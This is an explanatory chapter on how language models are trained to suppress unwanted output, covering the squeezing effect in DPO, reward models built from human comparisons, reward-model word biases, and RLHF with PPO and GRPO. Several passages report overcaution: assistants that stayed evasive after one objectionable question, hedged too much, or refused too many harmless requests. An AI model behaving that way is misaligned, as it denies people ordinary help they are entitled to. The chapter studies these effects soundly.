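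The unlikelihood term lowers the unwanted token's logit by $p_c$, whereas the plain penalty, which reverses the usual loss, lowers it by $1 - p_c$. The plain penalty therefore has the largest effect on the logits of tokens that are already rare, while the effect of the unlikelihood term shrinks as the token becomes rarer. The two give identical results at a probability of 0.50, as with "crap", but differ widely at 0.10. An unlikelihood step against "fun" takes it only from 0.10 to 0.09 and leaves "crap" at 0.51, whereas the plain penalty takes "crap" to 0.61.

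### The squeezing effect

In the table, the plain penalty on "fun" raises the probability of "crap" by 11 points and lowers that of "rubbish" and "work" along with "fun", even though the update contains nothing about those other three words. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. Penalising an already improbable token moves probability to the model's most probable token, and some of that probability comes from tokens that nobody penalised.

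The softmax causes this because it divides each word's exponentiated logit by the sum for all the words. The penalty raises the other three logits by 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, which multiplies their exponentials by 1.65, 1.28 and 1.16. The sum grows by a factor of 1.36, mostly because of "crap". Only "crap" gains probability, because only its exponential grows by a larger factor than the sum.

For a small step, the relative change in the probability of another token $i$ when the developer penalises token $t$ is

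$$\frac{\Delta p_i}{p_i} \approx \eta\,(p_i + p_t - C), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2$$

In the example, $C$ is 0.345. The probability of "crap" is above $C$, so a penalty on "crap" raises the probability of every other word. "Fun" has a probability of 0.10, so a small penalty on it raises the probability of only those words above 0.245. "Rubbish" is just above 0.245, so its probability rises for a very small step and then falls as the step gets larger. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* makes a similar distinction between "peak" tokens and "valley" tokens. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and at most positions nearly all of them are valley tokens.

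Ren and Sutherland first tested the effect in a simple classifier with 50 possible outputs, most of them improbable. When they penalised the most probable output, its probability went to the next three most probable outputs. When they penalised an output with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the probability of the most probable output rose sharply and the probabilities of all the others fell, including those three.

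They then looked for the same effect in language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. Almost every answer they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's top choice at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

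Training that squeezes probability into the model's top choices reinforces whatever the model already favoured, which is not necessarily good. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, connects this with models that get stuck in a loop, and shows an answer that thanks the user over and over. A penalty meant to remove one kind of unwanted output can therefore produce the repetition that unlikelihood training was designed to remove.

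Squeezing may not be the whole explanation. In DPO every penalty comes with a matching reward, and the two cancel the squeezing when they apply to the same context (last row of the table). Ren replies that the contexts match only until the two answers diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the reward and penalty cancel the squeezing at the first differing word, but after that they apply to different contexts. Ren tested this with a 16-token vocabulary and random sequences. Rewards alone made the predictions flatter, while paired rewards and penalties made them more concentrated.

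*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives a different explanation for the falling probability of preferred answers, which is that the two answers in a pair are too similar inside the network. In experiments that trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts, probability moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, and the model became less safe. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the training data prevented this. The two explanations are compatible, but the earlier one suggests avoiding penalties on improbable answers, while this one suggests avoiding pairs of similar answers.

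### Remedies for squeezing

Developers can avoid penalising improbable answers by penalising only answers that the model has just written, which are usually fairly probable. When developers have to use a fixed dataset, Ren and Sutherland suggest first fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when the penalties begin. After four passes of DPO, answers from a model trained this way beat those of a conventionally trained model 69 percent of the time when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60 percent of the time when Claude was.

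This is an awkward remedy for unwanted output because it trains the model to produce the text the developer wants to remove. Ren acknowledges the risk when rejected answers contain sensitive or inappropriate material, and suggests deleting that material first or fine-tuning on a range of acceptable alternatives instead.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, reduce the penalty on a rejected answer by multiplying it by a "cooling weight", which is close to 1 if the model might still give the answer and close to 0 if it has almost stopped giving it. DPO already weakens its updates once a model separates the two answers well, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it does so too late for answers that are only moderately improbable. A model with 72 billion weights that handles images and text scored 89.6 on MMBench, a general test, when trained with their method,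 and 84.9 with ordinary DPO. They also changed the fine-tuning stage and used more of the model's own answers, so the cooling weight accounts for only part of the gain, although their tests of each component suggest it was the main part. They tested image captions and questions about images, and did not measure toxicity.

However, discarding penalties on rare tokens can destabilize training. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and found that restricting the penalties on low-probability tokens made the model's predictions more spread out and caused training to collapse. These penalties concentrate the model's predictions, and some of that concentration appears to keep training stable.

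Training on the model's own answers may not remove squeezing either. Huo, Wang and colleagues (*SPS*, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. The share of problems solved did not keep rising with more training, which they attribute to squeezing. They then alternated reinforcement learning with rounds of training on a sample of the model's own earlier answers, favouring the improbable ones. This raised one model's share from 53 to 63 percent on one set of competition problems. The evidence that squeezing stopped the rise is indirect, because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers for other reasons.

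### Penalising a whole answer

So far each penalty has applied to one chosen word. In practice, people usually judge whole answers, and training has to turn each judgement into updates for the answer's tokens. Suppose a rater rejects "The meeting was a load of crap and ended at four." The rater objects only to "crap", but the penalty also applies to "meeting", "ended" and "four".

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO gives every token in the preferred and rejected answers a gradient and scales them all by the same factor, regardless of which token caused the rejection. The factor is about one half while the model does not distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, and approaches zero as it learns to.

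The logits still don't all fall by the same amount, because each falls by $1 - p$ times the shared factor. The logit of a nearly certain word, such as "of" after "a load", hardly changes. The logit of a harmless but less predictable word can fall more than that of the offensive one. If "four" had a probability of 0.10 and "crap" 0.50, the logit of "four" would fall almost twice as much.

Developers could reduce the damage by pairing the rejected answer with one that differs only in the offensive word. The updates on the shared opening would then cancel exactly, and those on the shared ending would mostly cancel. But *Unintentional Unalignment* found that pairs of very similar answers are risky.

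Another approach, *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), gives each token in the rejected answer its own penalty weight, based on an estimate of how much penalising that token would harm the preferred answers. For each rejected token, it calculates the change in the model's weights that would make the token more likely. It compares this with the change that would make the paired preferred answer more likely, and with the average of such changes over the whole dataset. If the token's change points in the same direction as either of these, penalising the token would work against the preferred behaviour, so the token gets a lower penalty weight. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected answer contains sound arithmetic and one wrong number, and most of the penalty falls on the wrong number.

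Dutulescu and colleagues' formula keeps every weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, so even the most harmless token receives some of the penalty. On 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, their method scored on average 0.97 points higher than ordinary DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best competing method. The gain is small, but when they loosened the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point, their method continued to improve while ordinary DPO got much worse. They did not test whether the method removes unwanted output with less damage to the rest of an answer.

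Several other methods differ mainly in how they identify the tokens responsible for a bad answer. Dutulescu and colleagues' review describes TIS-DPO, which compares the probabilities that two contrasting models give each token, and AAO, which reduces the penalty on tokens that also have a close match in the preferred answer. AAO ignores context, so it can reduce the penalty on a wrong "2" because a correct "2" appears elsewhere. Step-DPO penalises a wrong solution only from its first wrong step onwards, but a person or a strong model has to find that step. Ren describes a similar method for reinforcement learning, which reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers where it most holds back correct answers. This method improved average scores on mathematics tests.

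Deciding which tokens to penalise is easiest when the unwanted output is a particular word, because the developer can penalise that token alone, as in unlikelihood training. It is much harder when a politely worded answer gives dangerous medical advice, because every word in it may be harmless in other contexts and only the combination is unwanted.

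## How is a reward model built from human judgements?

Reinforcement learning needs a judgement on every answer the language model writes during training, and there are far more answers than people can read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train the reward model on them. The reward model takes any prompt and answer and outputs a single number, called the reward.

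### Why people compare answers

People use rating scales differently, which is a problem if a reward model is trained on scores from 1 to 5. A 3 from a harsh marker may mean the same as a 4 from a lenient one, but "A is better than B" means the same from both. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or 5 only 10 percent of the time, and another did so 81 percent of the time. When annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to each other's.

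AI judges have a similar problem. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) had a language model judge creative writing and found that rankings based on its scores were 4.5 times noisier than its direct comparisons.

However, comparing answers can produce different judgements from scoring them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers individually and in pairs, and the two sets of ratings were inconsistent in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that people look at different qualities when two answers are side by side. Comparisons also lose information. If a labeler prefers one insulting answer to another, the label does not record that both are unacceptable.

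### Turning comparisons into a number

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned GPT-3, removed the layer that produces the logits, and trained the network to output one number for each pair of prompt and answer. The rest of the network kept what it had learned about language in pretraining.

The labels don't specify what that number should be, only which of two answers the labeler preferred. To connect the two, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

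$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This formula is the softmax again, applied to two rewards instead of a whole vocabulary of logits. With rewards of +1 and −1, it gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368), or an 88 percent probability that people will prefer the first answer.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the other, then

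$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

| Gap between the rewards | Predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the labeler does | Loss if the labeler doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training pushes the preferred answer's reward up and the other's down, each in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome the labeler did not choose. With a reward gap of 2, the push is 0.12 if the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer and 0.88 if not. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer A, the pushes cancel when the model predicts a 73 percent chance that A is preferred, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency.

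Only the difference between the two responses' rewards affects the loss. Rewards of 101 and 99 give the same 88 percent probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred as rewards of +1 and −1, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the rewards so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

### InstructGPT's reward model

For InstructGPT, the contractors who wrote the demonstrations also ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, because one ranking yields many pairs, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. But these pairs share answers. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by using all the pairs from a ranking in the same update.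 This also took less computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

The reward model had 6 billion weights, although the largest language model trained with it had 175 billion. Larger reward models needed more computing power to run, and their training could be unstable.

Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. To test how well reward models predict the choices of new people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by labelers they had not.

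No model could predict every choice of people who disagree with each other, so those figures should be judged against a maximum below 100 percent. The best possible model would be right about 84 percent of the time if the disagreement were spread evenly over all the comparisons, but only 73 percent of the time if labelers were unanimous on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest. The small drop in accuracy for unfamiliar labelers suggests that the model had learned preferences the two groups of labelers shared, although both groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

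Those instructions limited how well the reward model could discourage harmful answers. Labellers put helpfulness first, as they had in the demonstrations, so their labels favoured an answer that helped with a harmful request over one that refused. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals for later work, partly because different applications need different limits and partly because a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

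### A separate signal for harm

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

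A reward model trained mainly on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance on comparisons of harmlessness, and vice versa. The two goals can conflict because, for example, the most helpful answer to a request for a bank robbery plan is also the most harmful. A model trained on both kinds of comparison learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Its predictions were slightly underconfident, meaning people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the Bradley-Terry formula predicted. A model trained only on helpfulness had almost no such error.

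In the red-teaming task, the answer the worker chose became part of the conversation, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful and contained few examples of a model handling a bad request well. Bai, Jones and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advise having workers continue from the better answer. The workers had also favoured evasive answers to harmful requests. According to a follow-up by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), *Constitutional AI*, the resulting assistant sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

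Another approach is to train two models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had labelers judge the same pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

Their labelers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and Ji and colleagues added those labels to the cost model's loss:

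$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,C}}$$

Here $C$ is the answer's cost and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The term is large when an unsafe answer has a negative cost or a safe one a positive cost. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas a reward of zero has no such meaning. When people graded the safety of answers separately, their boundary fell in about the same place. The cost model can rate two insulting answers as both unacceptable, which a model trained only on comparisons can't do.

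In tests on three small models, training with separate labels worked better than training with a single label that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. With separate labels, judges found one model's answers more harmless than those of its untuned version in 94.0 percent of comparisons, compared with 88.6 percent with the single label. Ji and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning method for the separate labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

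### Written rules and AI judges

Labellers may fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, and their labels go out of date when the developer changes its rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI collected labels for requests about self-harm, some labellers favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Correcting the reward model would have required new labels.

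Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human labels for harm with labels from an AI. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. For each harmful prompt, they gave a language model two answers and asked which better fitted one of the principles. They then trained a reward model on the AI's choices together with human labels for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, though this instruction did reflect the researchers' aim of building an assistant that explained its objections instead of avoiding the question.

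A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues wanted tighter control, so they broke OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no statements. For example, one statement was that the answer contains a short apology, and another was that it contains judgmental language, such as "That request is reprehensible." A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is then

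$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's estimates or a combination of them, and $w_i$ is its weight.

Suppose that a user asks how to build a bomb. The helpfulness model might give working instructions a reward of 2 and a polite refusal −1. If the rules add −4 to the instructions and +1 to the refusal, the totals are −2 and 0, and the refusal wins. (These numbers are invented.)

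To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that complied. They then fitted the weights so that the totals ranked these answers correctly. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader had to be a capable model, because the smallest one they tried judged the statements correctly only 44 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the largest.

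A model trained with these rules scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. A model trained with human safety labels scored 91.7, below the 95.8 of a model trained only to be helpful. The human labels made the model safer but also led it to refuse too many harmless requests.

Developers still use written principles in this way. Anthropic uses the constitution it released in January 2026 to create training data and rank answers, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Some recent reward models compare answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with AI agents that handle private information, a language model trained on human annotations compares every pair in a group of answers on a scale from −2 to +2. An answer's reward is its average margin over the others. The model judges each pair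 in both orders because AI judges can favour an answer for its position.

### Whose judgement does a reward model learn?

InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Researchers at OpenAI wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the reward model also learned the researchers' preferences. For example, the instructions told labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison.

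Early on at Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of the data. Bai, Jones and colleagues chose which workers to keep by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without checking whether they agreed with the researchers. When the researchers did check, the workers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time. The workers seldom verified facts and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

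People may agree more about harm than about helpfulness. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed on 86 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 70 percent of helpfulness comparisons. The annotators were all university students, and a more varied group might agree less.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree. Their preferences conflicted in 39 percent of examples in one dataset and 24 percent in another. Most conflicts came from unclear prompts or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, and relatively few came from mistakes.

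Safety was another source of disagreement. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and the annotators disagreed about whether it was better to object that there were none or to begin listing some. They also disagreed about which of two refusals was better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite research in which people's judgements of offensive language varied with their background and identity. A reward model trained mostly on one group's labels may therefore give a high reward to a joke that another group finds insulting.

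Developers commonly settle disagreements between labelers by majority vote, which removes them from the training data. If three of four labelers prefer answer A, training on all four labels pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance that A is preferred. If the dataset records only that A won, training keeps widening the gap. A reward model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on majority votes gave one answer a 66 percent chance of winning even when most labelers had called the pair a tie. Training on every label lowered this to 58 percent, but the model still favoured one answer about as strongly when labelers were divided as when they agreed.

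A single number per answer also can't distinguish between two answers that nobody has strong feelings about and two that divide people evenly, because the rewards are equal in both cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer, which made it better at identifying the comparisons that divide people. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when the text particularly affects that group.

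People who label unwanted output have to read a lot of it. Bai, Jones and colleagues warned their workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. They also raised the pay for one task after workers reported slow responses from the model. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time labelers for eight hours a day, five days a week, at an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, compared with a local minimum wage of $3.69. Both accounts come from the employers, and neither measures how the work affected the labelers.

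### Which words do reward models favour and punish?

A reward model can learn to score an answer by a word in it instead of by what the answer means. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies (roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

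One model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave its highest rewards to variants of "love" and "wonder". It gave its lowest rewards to slurs, profanity and words for rape and murder, as a developer would hope. Another model by the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, gave most of its lowest rewards to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave very low rewards to words for groups of people. The first model ranked "Blacks" near the bottom, and the second ranked only one token below "homosexuals". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so the models learn to penalise the words themselves. Hate speech classifiers have a similar fault.

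The researchers then compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices that volunteers had made on a website between pairs of items from Wikipedia. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the ten models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers were not a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

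Most of the models also distinguished more finely between good words than between bad ones when the question asked for the greatest or best thing. That is a weakness because a model meant to suppress harmful text has to tell a slightly bad answer from a terrible one. When the question asked for the worst thing, the models were on average more sensitive to differences between negative words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that asking labelers which answer is better, instead of which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to harm. Anthropic did ask which answer was worse in its red-teaming task.

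Common words tended to get higher rewards than rare ones. This is partly because positive words are more common in English, but after the researchers allowed for this, the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. Nobody had asked labelers to reward common words, so the preference may come from pretraining.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, gives stronger evidence that pretraining affects the rewards. Reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

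To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models on both families, with the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more comparisons reduced it further, and with about 100,000 it mostly disappeared. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. The study shows that the choice of base model partly determines which words a reward model favours. The researchers tested words for values, not slurs, so it doesn't show how much of a base model's tolerance for insults remains in its reward model.

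## How is the reward model used to tune the language model further?

The third step needs no new human judgements because the reward model scores the language model's answers. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". It starts as the fine-tuned model from the first step, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of that model, the "reference model", for comparison.

In each round, the program picks a batch of prompts and the policy writes one or more answers to each. The reward model gives every answer a reward, and the program subtracts the expected reward for that prompt to get the answer's advantage. It then updates the policy to make the answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The updated policy writes the answers in the next round, and the cycle often repeats thousands of times.

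Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers for this stage of InstructGPT's training, without demonstrations or rankings. They note that a developer can also repeat the second and third steps by having people compare the newest policy's answers and training a new reward model on the results. Most of their comparisons, however, came from models fine-tuned only by supervised learning.

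### The objective and the KL penalty

The training does not maximise the reward alone. For InstructGPT, the full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\ln \pi(x)\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average runs over the policy's own answers and the second over pretraining text.

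The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. If the policy has doubled the probability of an answer, the logarithm is 0.69, so at a $\beta$ of 0.5 the penalty subtracts 0.35 from the reward whenever the policy gives that answer. If an answer has become less probable, the logarithm is negative and the term adds to the reward instead. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

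One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that strays far from such text can earn high rewards for bad answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a second reason, which would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Researchers had already seen early signs of this collapse in translation, summarisation and story writing, where training on reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

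The term with $\gamma$ rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some standard tests. In principle, the term also pulls the model back towards web text, which includes insults, but it had little effect on which answers the labelers preferred.

### The policy gradient

In supervised fine-tuning, the program can calculate how the loss changes with each weight because the example text is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on which words the program happens to draw, and a random draw has no slope. The usual way round this is the policy gradient. The expected reward is the sum of every possible answer's probability times its reward, and its slope is

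$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

because the slope of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the slope of $\ln \pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's answers, so the program can estimate it from a sample. For each answer it works out which change to the weights would make the answer more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and adds up the results. It needs only the reward model's score.

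For a given answer, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from the same change to the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows that the main training methods fit one formula and differ only in where the answers come from and in the number that multiplies each update. That number is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but it can be large, small or negative in reinforcement learning.

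Using the advantage instead of the raw reward leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. Take the sentence "The meeting was a load of" again, with the probabilities the model had after the training step towards "work". Suppose that the reward model gives −1 to "crap", 0 to "rubbish", and 1 to both "work" and "fun". The average reward is then 0.15, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.15, 0.85 and 0.85. Averaged over many samples, each logit changes by the word's probability times its advantage:

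| | crap | rubbish | work | fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | −0.37 | −0.03 | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| Probability after | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

"Rubbish" loses a little because its reward is slightly below average. As the policy improves, the average rises and "rubbish" falls further behind.

Because the update depends on the word's probability, training has little direct effect on words that the policy rarely produces. If a slur appears in one answer in 10,000, a policy that answers each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts once will produce it about three times, and the reward model can penalise it only in those answers.

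### PPO and GRPO

Generating answers is slow, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. But the advantages were estimated for the policy that generated the answers, and each update changes the policy. Repeated updates on one batch can therefore move the weights much too far.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI addressed this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With the advantage $A$ and a limit $\epsilon$ of, say, 0.2, the program maximises

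$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once "crap" has fallen from 0.32 to 0.256, a further fall earns nothing more from that batch. At this pace, bringing it down to about 0.01 takes some 15 batches. The limit applies only to improvements. If "crap" has somehow become more probable, the full amount counts and the program can correct it.

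On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82. The same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. In RLHF, clipping limits how far the policy moves in one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole of training.

PPO takes a lot of memory. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook, lists four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model. At each token, the value model estimates the reward the finished answer will get, and the program uses this estimate as its expected reward. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward model scores only the finished answer.

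DeepSeekMath introduced a method without a value model, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage. For four answers with rewards of −1, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per prompt.

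Even a group of 64 answers may not include one the developer wants to suppress. If the policy writes "crap" in 1.2 percent of its answers, nearly half of all groups of 64 will not contain the word. If it does so in 0.02 percent, about 99 groups in 100 will not contain it. Training on those groups can make "crap" less probable only by making other words more probable.

### What a model can learn from its own answers

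Demonstrations don't show a model what it does wrong. Suppose a fine-tuned model habitually apologises three times in one answer. No demonstration addresses this habit directly, because none of the contractors wrote such an answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the three apologies itself, the reward model can give the answer a low score, and the update makes them less probable. People can also provide more feedback by comparing answers, because comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

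DeepSeekMath tested two parts of this on a small model that solved mathematics problems. In the first test, two copies of the model trained only on correct answers. One copy used answers from the original model, and the other used answers from its own current version. They did about equally well at first, but the second did better later, when its answers differed more from the original model's. GRPO, which also penalises wrong answers, did better still. However, GRPO also scales each update by the size of the reward, so the penalties may not explain all of the gain.

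In Ouyang and colleagues' work on general assistants, labelers preferred the output of models trained with PPO to that of models trained on demonstrations alone. They also preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on demonstrations and then with PPO, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

DeepSeekMath also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote among many answers to the same question, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. The paper concludes that the training made correct answers more frequent without giving the model new abilities. It studied a model with 7 billion weights in early 2024, and developers have since run far larger training programmes. For suppressing unwanted words, making inoffensive answers more frequent may be enough, because the base model can usually write them already.

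### Why the probability never reaches zero

The objective without the pretraining term has an exact solution. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the reward minus the penalty has to be the same for every answer:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for the policy gives

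$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old one times e to the power of the reward divided by $\beta$. In the four-word example, this is the same as adding $r/\beta$ to each logit.

| | crap | rubbish | work | fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
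| Reference model | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.073 | 0.131 | 0.627 | 0.169 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.734 | 0.198 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.781 | 0.211 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.5, for example, 0.32 × e⁻² = 0.043, and dividing by the total of 3.73 gives about 1.2 percent for "crap". Halving $\beta$ lowers that to about 0.02 percent. "Work" and "fun" have the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps "work" 3.7 times as probable as "fun" in every row, which preserves variety.

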